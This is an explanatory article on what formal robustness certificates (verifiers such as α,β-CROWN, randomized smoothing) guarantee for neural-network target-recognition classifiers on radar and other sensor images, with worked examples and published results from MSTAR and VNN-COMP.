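# What local robustness certificates mean for automatic target recognition classifiers

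## Target recognition, deception and the claim a certificate makes

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes, such as T-72 tank or ZIL-131 truck. In current systems a neural network usually assigns the class, and a small, carefully chosen change to the input can make it assign a different one. A local robustness certificate is a proof that, for one given image, no change to the pixels within a stated size will change the assigned class. Most work on such proofs concerns photographs and a hypothetical opponent who edits pixels. Military opponents can seldom edit pixels, but they can paint, cover or heat the vehicle, attach metal to it, or put a dummy in its place.

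A network may correctly classify a radar image of a 2S1, a Soviet self-propelled howitzer, with a certificate proving that the classification stays the same under every pixel change up to some small radius. If the crew then mounts a metal reflector on the hull, the radar records a new bright spot, which changes a handful of pixels by a large amount. The proof is still true, but the new image falls outside the region it covers.

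Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, tested defences against a simulated attack on 500 radar images of ten vehicle types. The attack algorithm added artificial scatterers (points or surfaces that return radar energy and show up as bright spots) to the target. One defence was randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority answer and can supply a certificate. With very faint noise (a standard deviation of 0.002), the smoothed classifier got 99.45% of the unaltered images right. Its accuracy fell to 62.91% with one added scatterer, 33.82% with two and 27.64% with three, about the same as the network's accuracy with no defence (59.19%, 33.54% and 30.51%). Stronger noise permits a larger certified radius, but at a standard deviation of 0.01 the classifier got only 28.91%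 of the unaltered images right.

Brignac and colleagues measured accuracy under attack and did not compute certified radii, so no certificate failed in this experiment. They also aimed the attacks at the undefended network, and an opponent who knew about the smoothing might do better. The result still shows how large the problem can be, because a defence that comes with a proof gave almost no protection against a change the proof does not cover.

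### From the sensor to the decision

The classifier is one step in a longer chain. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical version of this chain to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. Once the sensor data have become an image, a fast prescreening step discards regions that obviously contain no target. A discrimination step then separates real targets from natural clutter in the remaining regions. The classifier receives an image chip, a small image cut out around each surviving object, and assigns a class to the object.

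Some systems add a reject option, which lets the software decline to classify a chip that resembles none of the known classes. *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013) measures outlier rejection as well as recognition accuracy. The system's output ultimately goes to a human operator or a weapon. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists reducing collateral damage and friendly fire, and supporting autonomous platforms, among the purposes of military ATR. Misidentification, including calling a non-target a target, affects all of these.

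An ordinary certificate covers only the classifier, not the steps before or after it. If a net hides a vehicle from the detector, the detector produces no image chip, so there is nothing to certify. If the detector cuts the chip a few pixels further to the left, the classifier receives a different input, which the certificate for the original chip may not cover. Even when the certificate guarantees that the class label won't change, it doesn't guarantee that the reject step will accept the answer, unless the proof includes that step.

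Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies most of the images in public research on the subject. The radar flies on an aircraft or satellite and sends out pulses along its path, and by combining the echoes a small antenna achieves the resolution of a very large one. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, set out the steps for a simulated airborne radar. For pulse *p* and frequency *f*ₖ the receiver records

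E(k, p) = E_T(fₖ) · exp(−i 4π fₖ Rₚ / c)

Here E_T is the target's response, Rₚ is the distance from the antenna to the target and *c* is the speed of light. The exponential term expresses distance as phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave returns, and the factor is 4π and not 2π because the pulse travels out and back. A back-projection algorithm combines the samples from all pulses into an image *x_c* of complex numbers. The classifier's input is then

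x = (20 log₁₀|x_c| − μ) / D

where the constants μ and D bring most values into the range from −1 to 1. A pixel in such an image is the logarithm of an echo's strength, so equal steps in pixel value stand for equal ratios of echo strength. (Other groups skip the logarithm, and their pixel values mean something else.)

A SAR image looks very different from a photograph. Corners and flat plates dominate it, tall parts appear to lean towards the radar, and the vehicle casts a radar shadow. Interference between echoes covers the image with a grainy pattern called speckle. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which scatterers dominate the image of an unchanged vehicle.

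A thermal infrared camera records radiation that objects emit, so its image depends on their surface temperature and on how readily the surface material radiates. A visible-light camera records reflected light, so it needs the sun or another light source. In the comparison by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, infrared and radar both work at night, and radar has by far the longest range. Both cameras are passive, while a radar reveals its position when it transmits. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007) note in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* that the conditions that disturb recognition also differ between these sensors. Deception depends on the sensor too, since a coat of paint can transform a truck's visible image but leave its radar image much as it was.

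### The MSTAR dataset and its operating conditions

Public work on radar target recognition relies heavily on one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and Air Force Research Laboratory released it in the 1990s. It contains airborne radar images of ground vehicles at a resolution of about 0.3 metres. Studies usually use a selection of ten classes: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The standard image chip is 128 × 128 pixels, with the vehicle in the centre.

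Researchers train on 3,671 chips from a depression angle of 17° (the radar's viewing angle below horizontal) and test on 3,203 chips from 15°. These 6,874 chips show only fourteen physical vehicles. According to the serial numbers in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's survey, these are three BMP-2s, three T-72s and one vehicle from each of the other eight classes. The common version of the test therefore uses the same individual vehicles as the training set, imaged at a depression angle two degrees smaller.

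*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of all SAR ATR studies still rely on MSTAR. It attributes this to the sensitivity of the data, the cost of collecting it and the difficulty of labelling radar images. The paper's dataset is far larger than MSTAR and covers five kinds of scene, but its 40 vehicle types are civilian, so it cannot directly replace MSTAR as a test of military recognition.

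Classifiers now reach about 99% accuracy on MSTAR, but some of that accuracy may come from the ground around the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, set the central 96 × 96 pixels of every chip to zero in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With only the vehicle visible, accuracy was 98.5%. Researchers have known since at least 2004 that the ground around a given vehicle is much the same in the training and test images, so a network can learn to classify by the ground. A network trained on whole chips could therefore use either the vehicle or the ground, and a proof that its answer is stable does not show which one it used.

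The 17°-to-15° test is the standard operating condition. Extended operating conditions differ more seriously from training, such as a different viewing angle, vehicle variant or background, a turned turret or open hatch (articulation), or partial concealment. Keydel, Lee and Moore explained in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that these matter because a recogniser that compares new images with measured examples can handle only the situations in its reference data. Zhou and colleagues count camouflage among the causes of extended conditions, so the line between an unusual scene and a deliberate deception is not sharp. There is also no single agreed extended test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found more than 33 kinds in the MSTAR literature, and more than 17 versions of the standard test, so results from different papers are often hard to compare.

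### Kinds of deception

Camouflage hides a target or changes how it appears to a sensor, using paint, nets, vegetation or covers that alter how heat escapes. A decoy is an object built to be mistaken for a target, such as an inflatable tank. A reflector is a metal shape, typically with plates that meet at right angles, that sends radar energy strongly back towards the radar and so adds a scatterer to the image. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image that the attacker can fill with any content to change the classifier's answer. Physically, it may be a printed sheet or a panel.

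These methods call for different responses from a classifier. A tank under a net or beside a reflector is still a tank, so the classifier's output should not change. If the object is a decoy, a classifier that consistently outputs "tank" is making the mistake the opponent wants.

The evidence about such attacks also varies in strength. A simulated physical attack is limited to changes that an object in the scene could cause, but researchers test it only on a computer. Both scatterer attacks in the study by Brignac and colleagues are of this kind. One searches for added scatterers that fool the classifier while keeping the image consistent with realistic scattering. The other changes the scattering parameters of the scene and passes them through a mathematical model of the radar. Goodwin and colleagues likewise perturbed the signal received from simulated targets before image formation, arguing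 that this is more realistic than changing pixels.

In an executed physical attack, someone builds the object, places it in a real scene and records it with a real sensor. Only such an attack shows that the object can be built and that it still works when it is placed imprecisely and viewed from an angle the attacker does not control.

### Measuring a change and stating the proof

A certificate requires a measure of the distance between two images, usually a norm. Which of two changes to an image is larger can depend on the norm used. As an example, we can take a four-pixel image with the values (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white.

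| Change | New image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel rises by 0.1 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The second pixel rises by 0.6 | (0.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance. L0 is the number of pixels that change, by whatever amount. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its L0 value. A certificate with an L∞ radius of 0.1 covers the faint overall brightening in the first row but not the single flash in the second. The flash is roughly what a new scatterer looks like, and an L0 certificate for one pixel covers it but not the brightening.

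The L2 length of a change also depends on how many pixels it affects. A 128 × 128 chip has 16,384 pixels, so raising every pixel by 0.01 produces a change with an L2 length of 128 × 0.01 = 1.28. This is longer than the change produced by turning one pixel from black to white.

All images within distance *r* of a given image *x* form a norm ball around it. Local robustness of a classifier *f* at *x* is the statement

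for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) = f(x)

This is the specification, the formal statement to be proved. A counterexample to it is an adversarial perturbation, which Goodwin and colleagues define as a small change that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For a correctly classified image, the certificate rules out every such change inside the ball. Other kinds of network need a different specification. For the network in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), which locates the centre of a path, the specification requires the numerical output to move by no more than a set tolerance. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a program that attempts the proof either proves robustness, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. An inconclusive result is not evidence that the classifier is fragile, since the proof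 method may be too coarse.

The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer throughout one region around one input. The input is a particular chip, and a proof for it does not transfer to another chip of the same vehicle. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that network designers typically want to know about all the relevant regions, or balls, but most verification programs check them one at a time. The norm and radius define the region and are usually chosen for mathematical convenience. The resulting region includes images that no radar could produce and omits images that a reflector can easily produce.

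The equation compares the network's answer on the original chip with its answers on perturbed copies, and does not include the true class. If the network classifies a T-72 as a truck, the certificate for that error can have as large a radius as one for a correct answer. In the field, nobody knows the true class when the chip arrives, so a certificate computed there shows only that the answer is stable within that radius.

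A test set permits a stronger measure because the true classes are known. Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof at radius *r* succeeds. If a network classifies 95 of 100 chips correctly and the proof succeeds for 60 of those 95, its certified accuracy at that radius is 60%. The other 40 chips are 5 errors, some of which may be stable, and 35 correct answers without a proof. The figure has no meaning without its norm and radius. For example, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), whose method Brignac and colleagues used as their baseline, state their guarantee for the L2 norm in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

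Brignac and colleagues report robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a classifier gets right under particular attacks. It is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack of the same size, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit. Their own defence replaces the noisy copies with synthetic views of the vehicle from other angles. With ten such views, it kept between 85.63% and 90.90% accuracy against the first of the two scatterer attacks, far more than randomized smoothing did. However, the defence provides no certificate, and Brignac and colleagues leave testing against an attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it to future work.

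## How a certificate is computed

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification. For local robustness, its inputs are a trained network, one image and the region the proof should cover. Most verifiers work through the network's arithmetic, so they need its structure and all its weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) assumes this white-box access throughout its survey of 39 verification methods. An army that bought an ATR system as a sealed program could not run such a verifier on it.

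The survey calls a proof method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. An unsound method is useless for certification because it may certify an image that an opponent can successfully attack. A sound but incomplete method is still useful because its proofs hold, although it fails to certify some robust images.

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the network computes one score for each of two classes:

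z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

z₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Here z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.3, so the classifier predicts the first class by a margin of z₁ − z₂ = 0.2. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin is above zero.

Both scores depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, which is 1 for this image. If s is at least 0.7, the margin is (s − 0.5) − (s − 0.7) = 0.2. If s is between 0.5 and 0.7, z₂ is zero and the margin is s − 0.5. If s is 0.5 or below, both scores are zero and the classes tie. When each pixel may fall by up to *r*, the sum can fall to 1 − 2r, so the predicted class stays the same for every L∞ change below the exact limit of 0.25.

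### Exact solvers

Exact solvers automate this division into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check over a box of inputs. Checking every combination of cases is difficult because the number of combinations can double with each ReLU.

One approach is to write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, use a verifier called Venus that works this way. In the usual encoding, a ReLU whose input *a* must lie between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u* becomes

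z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ uδ,  z ≤ a − l(1 − δ),  with δ = 0 or 1

Setting δ = 1 forces z = a, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0. Further constraints describe the region around the image, and a final one requires some other class to score at least as high as the original one. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds them, they include a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the specification.

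Satisfiability solvers treat the same question as a logic problem. They choose states for some of the ReLUs and check whether that combination is arithmetically possible. If it isn't, they record the conflict so they never try the combination again.

Branch and bound can avoid listing every case. The verifier first computes a rough lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and if the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose state is uncertain, splits the problem into one part for each state, and computes a new bound for each part. It discards the parts with positive bounds and keeps splitting the others. In the example at r = 0.2, the sum s lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and only the second ReLU is uncertain. If that ReLU is active, the margin is 0.2. If it is inactive, s lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin is at least 0.1, so these two cases complete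 the proof.

An exact solver with unlimited time always returns either a proof or a counterexample. In practice it has a time limit, and "unknown" means it ran out of time or memory. This happens often with large networks, because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

A solver also checks only one radius at a time. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for the largest provable radius for each image by running queries at several radii in parallel and using each result to narrow the range. For eleven of the twelve networks that recognise handwritten digits, the radii fitted a log-normal distribution, which is skewed with a long tail of large values. Some images that were easy to attack on one network needed a much larger change on another. For networks trained on small colour photographs or German traffic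 signs, exact verification often took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

These radii also hold for only one set of weights. If a developer retrains an ATR network to add a new vehicle, the verifier has to recompute every certificate.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces the search through cases with a calculation that moves through the network layer by layer. The simplest version gives every quantity an interval, from its lowest possible value to its highest. If each pixel in the example may change by up to *r*, the sum lies between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r. For small *r*, z₁ therefore lies between 0.5 − 2r and 0.5 + 2r, and z₂ between 0.3 − 2r and 0.3 + 2r. Subtracting the highest z₂ from the lowest z₁ gives a lower bound on the margin:

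(0.5 − 2r) − (0.3 + 2r) = 0.2 − 4r

This is positive only when *r* is below 0.05, a fifth of the exact limit. The limit is lower because the subtraction combines the lowest z₁, which requires a small sum, with the highest z₂, which requires a large one, and no image has both. The method allows this combination because it reduces each score to a pair of numbers, which don't show that the two scores share the term s.

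Linear bounds keep the shared term because they bound each quantity above and below by linear functions of the inputs. While *r* is below 0.15, both ReLUs are certain to be active, so z₁ = s − 0.5 and z₂ = s − 0.7 exactly. The sum s then cancels in z₁ − z₂, which equals 0.2.

When a ReLU's state is uncertain, the verifier encloses its bent graph between straight lines. At r = 0.2 the input to the second ReLU, s − 0.7, lies between −0.1 and 0.7. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph gives z₂ ≤ 0.875(s − 0.6), and so

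z₁ − z₂ ≥ (s − 0.5) − 0.875(s − 0.6) = 0.125s + 0.025

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 0.6, where it equals 0.1. Since this is positive, the image is certified at a radius where intervals fall far short of certifying it. The next table compares the lower bounds on the margin at four radii; a positive bound proves that no perturbation within that radius changes the classification.

| Radius r | Intervals | Linear bounds | True lowest margin |
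|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |

At a radius of 0.10, the interval method returns "unknown" even though the image is robust. At 0.30, linear bounds also return "unknown", this time because the classifier's answer can change at the image (0.3, 0.1), which scores zero for both classes. The failed bound alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

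CROWN is a widely used method that extends linear bounds to networks with many layers. In the example, the bounds certify every radius below the exact limit because only one ReLU is uncertain. A real network may have thousands of uncertain ReLUs. Each one loosens the bounds somewhat, and the looseness accumulates from layer to layer. α-CROWN refines CROWN by adjusting the slopes of the lines to get the best final bound. At a radius of 0.30 in the example, the best slope improves the bound from −0.1 to −0.075. β-CROWN also refines CROWN by adding the case-splitting of branch and bound, so a verifier can start with fast bounds and split cases only where those bounds fail.

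A network's certified accuracy can vary considerably with the choice of verifier. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) tested two incomplete methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The faster method certified 14% of the images. The slower one certified 22%, and often failed to converge when used on its own. When they ran the faster method first and used the slower one only on the remaining images, they certified 36%, and the time fell from 156 minutes to 72. At most 48% of the images could have been robust. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weak classifier, a weak verifier or both.

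### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing only requires running the classifier many times, so it works for a network of any size or design and, in principle, for a program whose internals cannot be inspected. The smoothed classifier *g* assigns to an image *x* the class that the original classifier *f* returns most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added independently to each pixel.

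Let p_A be the probability that *f* returns the most common class for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of *g* cannot change under any pixel change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

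The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with these probabilities. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two classes, the worst *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, so that the shift carries as many copies as possible into the other class. For that classifier, the probability of the original class falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

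This bound reaches one half, where *g* could change its answer, when ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The general formula gives the same radius when p_B = 1 − p_A.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. No method can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because the certificate must hold for the worst classifier consistent with them. Real networks are seldom that bad. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier, they changed its answer for 17% of certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius.

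Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to identify the leading class, then another 100,000 to count how often *f* returned that class. The procedure computes a lower confidence limit for p_A from this count, takes p_B to be one minus that limit, and applies the formula. They set the confidence level so that each run had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate.

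The number of samples affects the radius a good deal. With σ = 0.25, if 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive the leading class, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57. If 99 of 100 copies do, the observed share is the same, but the limit is only 0.911 and the radius falls to 0.34. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. At the noise level of 0.002 that Brignac and colleagues used on radar images, the maximum radius is below 0.008.

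The certification procedure abstains when the lower limit for p_A is one half or less. As with an "unknown" result, the image may still be robust. Ordinary classification, which uses fewer samples, also abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

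An opponent could try to make the classifier abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave the two leading classes almost tied, so the classifier abstains much of the time. When it abstains, an ATR operator would see a target without a label. The certificate would still be true, because it only rules out a change in the class that *g* would give with unlimited samples.

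The certificate also applies only to *g*. A far smaller change to the image may alter the original network *f*'s answer, so the proof does not protect a system that runs *f* once on each image chip. To benefit, the system must classify many noisy copies of every chip when it is in operation. It also needs an *f* that can recognise noisy images, which usually means training it on them. In 2019, classifying an ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, while computing one certificate took 110 seconds.

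Smoothing was the first method to provide certificates for photographs of that size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, for a classifier that got 67% of the unaltered images right. Certified accuracy fell to 37% at a radius of 1.0 and to 12% at 3.0. These 2019 results do not show what smoothing can achieve today.

### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

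The best current comparison of exact solvers and bound propagation methods is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. The organisers run all the entries on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, "unknown" scores nothing, and a wrong result loses 150. Guessing therefore scores better on average than reporting "unknown" only if the guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16.

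The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Its developers, led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, had won the verification competition VNN-COMP four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024) in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. They won again in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

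In 2026 α,β-CROWN took first place once more. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, credit it with solving 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without any splitting, proved only 544. (It also ran without a graphics processor and on fewer kinds of task, so splitting accounts for only part of the gap.)

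The 94% is not an estimate of the share of real-world classifiers that a verifier can handle, because the competition's tasks have to fit into a few hours of computing and many concern networks with only a handful of inputs. The two image networks that use the transformer design, which is common in large modern models, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 tasks, some of which allow only one pixel to change. One group of tasks covers object detection, the step before classification in an ATR system, but its detector is a much reduced version of a standard one and works on images of 52 × 52 pixels.

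Certified accuracy better shows what is possible across a whole test set. One set of competition tasks came from six networks trained to be easier to certify. The developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and the TinyImageNet images are 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. An L∞ radius of 2/255 allows every colour value to change by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

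| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

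The networks trained for the larger CIFAR-10 radius classified less than 58% of the unaltered images correctly, so robustness over a wider region came with much lower ordinary accuracy. The time-outs also make some comparisons uncertain, such as whether the wide or the standard network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every timed-out image were robust, it would reach 74.61% and the standard network 72.62%.

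All these proofs depend on the verifier being free of errors. The competition recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for several other entries. Rounding can also make the proof and the running system disagree when an answer is very close to a class boundary, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed network calculates with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until that is routine, accepting most certificates means trusting the program that produced them.

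### The Boeing networks and the record for ATR

Two studies by researchers at Imperial College London and Boeing come closer to target recognition. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency helped fund both. In the first, Kouvaros and colleagues examined a network with about 100,000 neurons that recognises ground vehicles and people in colour images of 255 × 255 pixels. The system reports anything else, such as an aircraft, as a novel object. The proof also covers this rejection, so it guarantees that a certified vehicle image will still be classified as a vehicle and not as a novel object.

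The existing version of Venus could not handle a network of this size, so the researchers wrote a more efficient encoding. They then chose 20 correctly classified images at random and allowed two hours for each proof.

| L∞ radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Even the successful proofs at the smallest radius took 2,500 seconds on average. One of the counterexamples at 0.01 changed the classification from vehicle to novel object. The verifier is several years old, and a current one might well resolve some of the time-outs, but the counterexamples would remain valid, so at least half of these images are not robust at 0.01. If both studies measured pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, that radius is only slightly larger than the 2/255 at which the specially trained CIFAR-10 network was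 certified on 66% of its images. Kouvaros and colleagues describe no special training for robustness, so training probably explains part of the difference, though the images and networks differ too.

The second study, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues' *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, concerns a network of about two million parameters that helps an aircraft land by finding 16 points on a runway. Its input is a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels, slightly smaller than a standard radar chip. With a limit of three hours per proof, Venus proved all 20 test images robust at an L∞ radius of 0.00000001. At a radius of 0.001, it proved none robust, found counterexamples for eight and ran out of time on the other twelve. The specification is stricter than one for a class label, because none of the 16 points may move by even a pixel.

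The network could be proved robust to much larger changes per pixel when only a small part of the image could change. With a radius of 0.01, it was robust on all the test images when only the pixels in neighbourhoods of size 2 around the runway points could change, but on none when the neighbourhoods had size 64. This is relevant to patches, although a patch usually changes its pixels by far more than 0.01.

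Neither network classifies military targets, and both use images from ordinary cameras. A limited search of the public literature in 2026 found no norm-ball certificate for an ATR classifier in military service. Such certificates may exist, since contractors and military laboratories do not publish everything they test. Researchers have tried randomized smoothing on radar images from MSTAR, but they used research networks rather than systems in service.

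## What a certified radius amounts to in sensor units

Verifiers report radii in pixel values, such as 2/255 or 0.01, which have no physical unit. Converting a radius to decibels of echo strength, degrees of temperature or fractions of daylight requires tracing the pixel value back through the preprocessing. Two classifiers with the same certified radius can have quite different guarantees in sensor units, because their developers turned sensor readings into pixels in different ways.

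### Decibels, clutter and bright scatterers

Goodwin and colleagues preprocessed radar images with x = (20 log₁₀|x_c| − μ)/D, which makes it easy to convert pixel changes to decibels. The constant μ is the average level of the dataset, and it shifts every pixel equally, so it does not affect the size of a change. The constant D is the number of decibels in one unit of pixel value, so a pixel change of Δx equals D × Δx decibels. They set D to 50, so a change of 0.01 equals 0.5 dB.

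Other scales are narrower. *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* (Kreucher, 2023) displays 128 × 128 chips of military vehicles over a range of 30 dB. *SAR Image Scaling, Dynamic Range, Radiometric Calibration, and Display* (Doerry, 2019) cites 30 to 40 dB as the range that people can perceive in a single image. If D is 30 dB and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 in a pixel is 0.3 dB, or about 7% of the echo's power.

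| L∞ radius | In decibels if D = 30 | In decibels if D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0.94 | 1.57 |

Speckle is a natural yardstick for these numbers. The patch of ground behind one pixel contains many small scatterers, and their echoes add up with effectively random phases. Fracastoro, Magli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling*, give the standard model, in which the recorded intensity is

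y = x · n

Here x is the reflectivity of the ground and n is a random factor with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum, so the random part has the same spread on bright and dark ground. For a single-look image, one made without averaging, the variance of ln n is π²/6, or about 1.64. The standard deviation is 1.28, or 5.6 dB after multiplying by 10/ln 10. Averaging four independent looks reduces the standard deviation to 2.3 dB but lowers the resolution.

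Speckle therefore has a standard deviation about 19 times as large as the 0.3 dB change. The comparison is fair for grass or soil but not for the brightest parts of a vehicle. Fracastoro and colleagues point out that the speckle model fails for smooth surfaces meeting at right angles, which are common on man-made objects. These surfaces return an extremely strong echo that speckle does not affect. If the echo is 30 dB above the receiver's noise, that noise changes its measured strength by only about 0.2 dB. A margin of 0.3 dB is therefore much smaller than the speckle on grass but larger than the typical effect of noise on the corner of a hull, at least while the viewing angle stays the same.

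Speckle changes with viewing angle, but the same scatterers seen from exactly the same position produce the same pattern, so it isn't strictly noise. Receiver noise changes on every pass. In Doerry's analysis it has the same statistical form as clutter, so pixels in a radar shadow also fluctuate by about 5.6 dB.

Speckle can put two radar images of the same scene far apart in L2 distance. The difference between two pixels with independent single-look speckle has a standard deviation of 7.9 dB, or 0.26 in pixel value when D is 30. Over a chip of 16,384 pixels, the typical L2 distance is 128 × 0.26, or about 34, ignoring any clipping at the ends of the scale. Two images of the same empty field, taken from different angles, would therefore lie far outside each other's certified balls if the radius were 0.5 or even 5.

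A classifier may still label both images correctly, because it learns in training to ignore random speckle and because random changes are much easier to withstand than the worst change of the same length. A certificate must hold for the worst change, so a radius smaller than the speckle can be a real achievement, but it cannot replace a test on repeated passes.

If a system skips the logarithm, the change in decibels that a given radius allows depends on how bright the pixel is. Doerry analyses a radar image of a test site in New Mexico, stored as magnitudes from 0 to 65,535. The median magnitude of the natural ground is 58, and the brightest reflector saturates the scale. After division by 65,535, the ground has a pixel value of about 0.0009. Adding 0.01 to a ground pixel makes it 12 times as strong, a rise of 22 dB, while subtracting 0.01 from the brightest pixel lowers it by less than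 0.1 dB. A certificate with an L∞ radius of 0.01 would cover large changes to the ground but almost none to the vehicle's bright scatterers.

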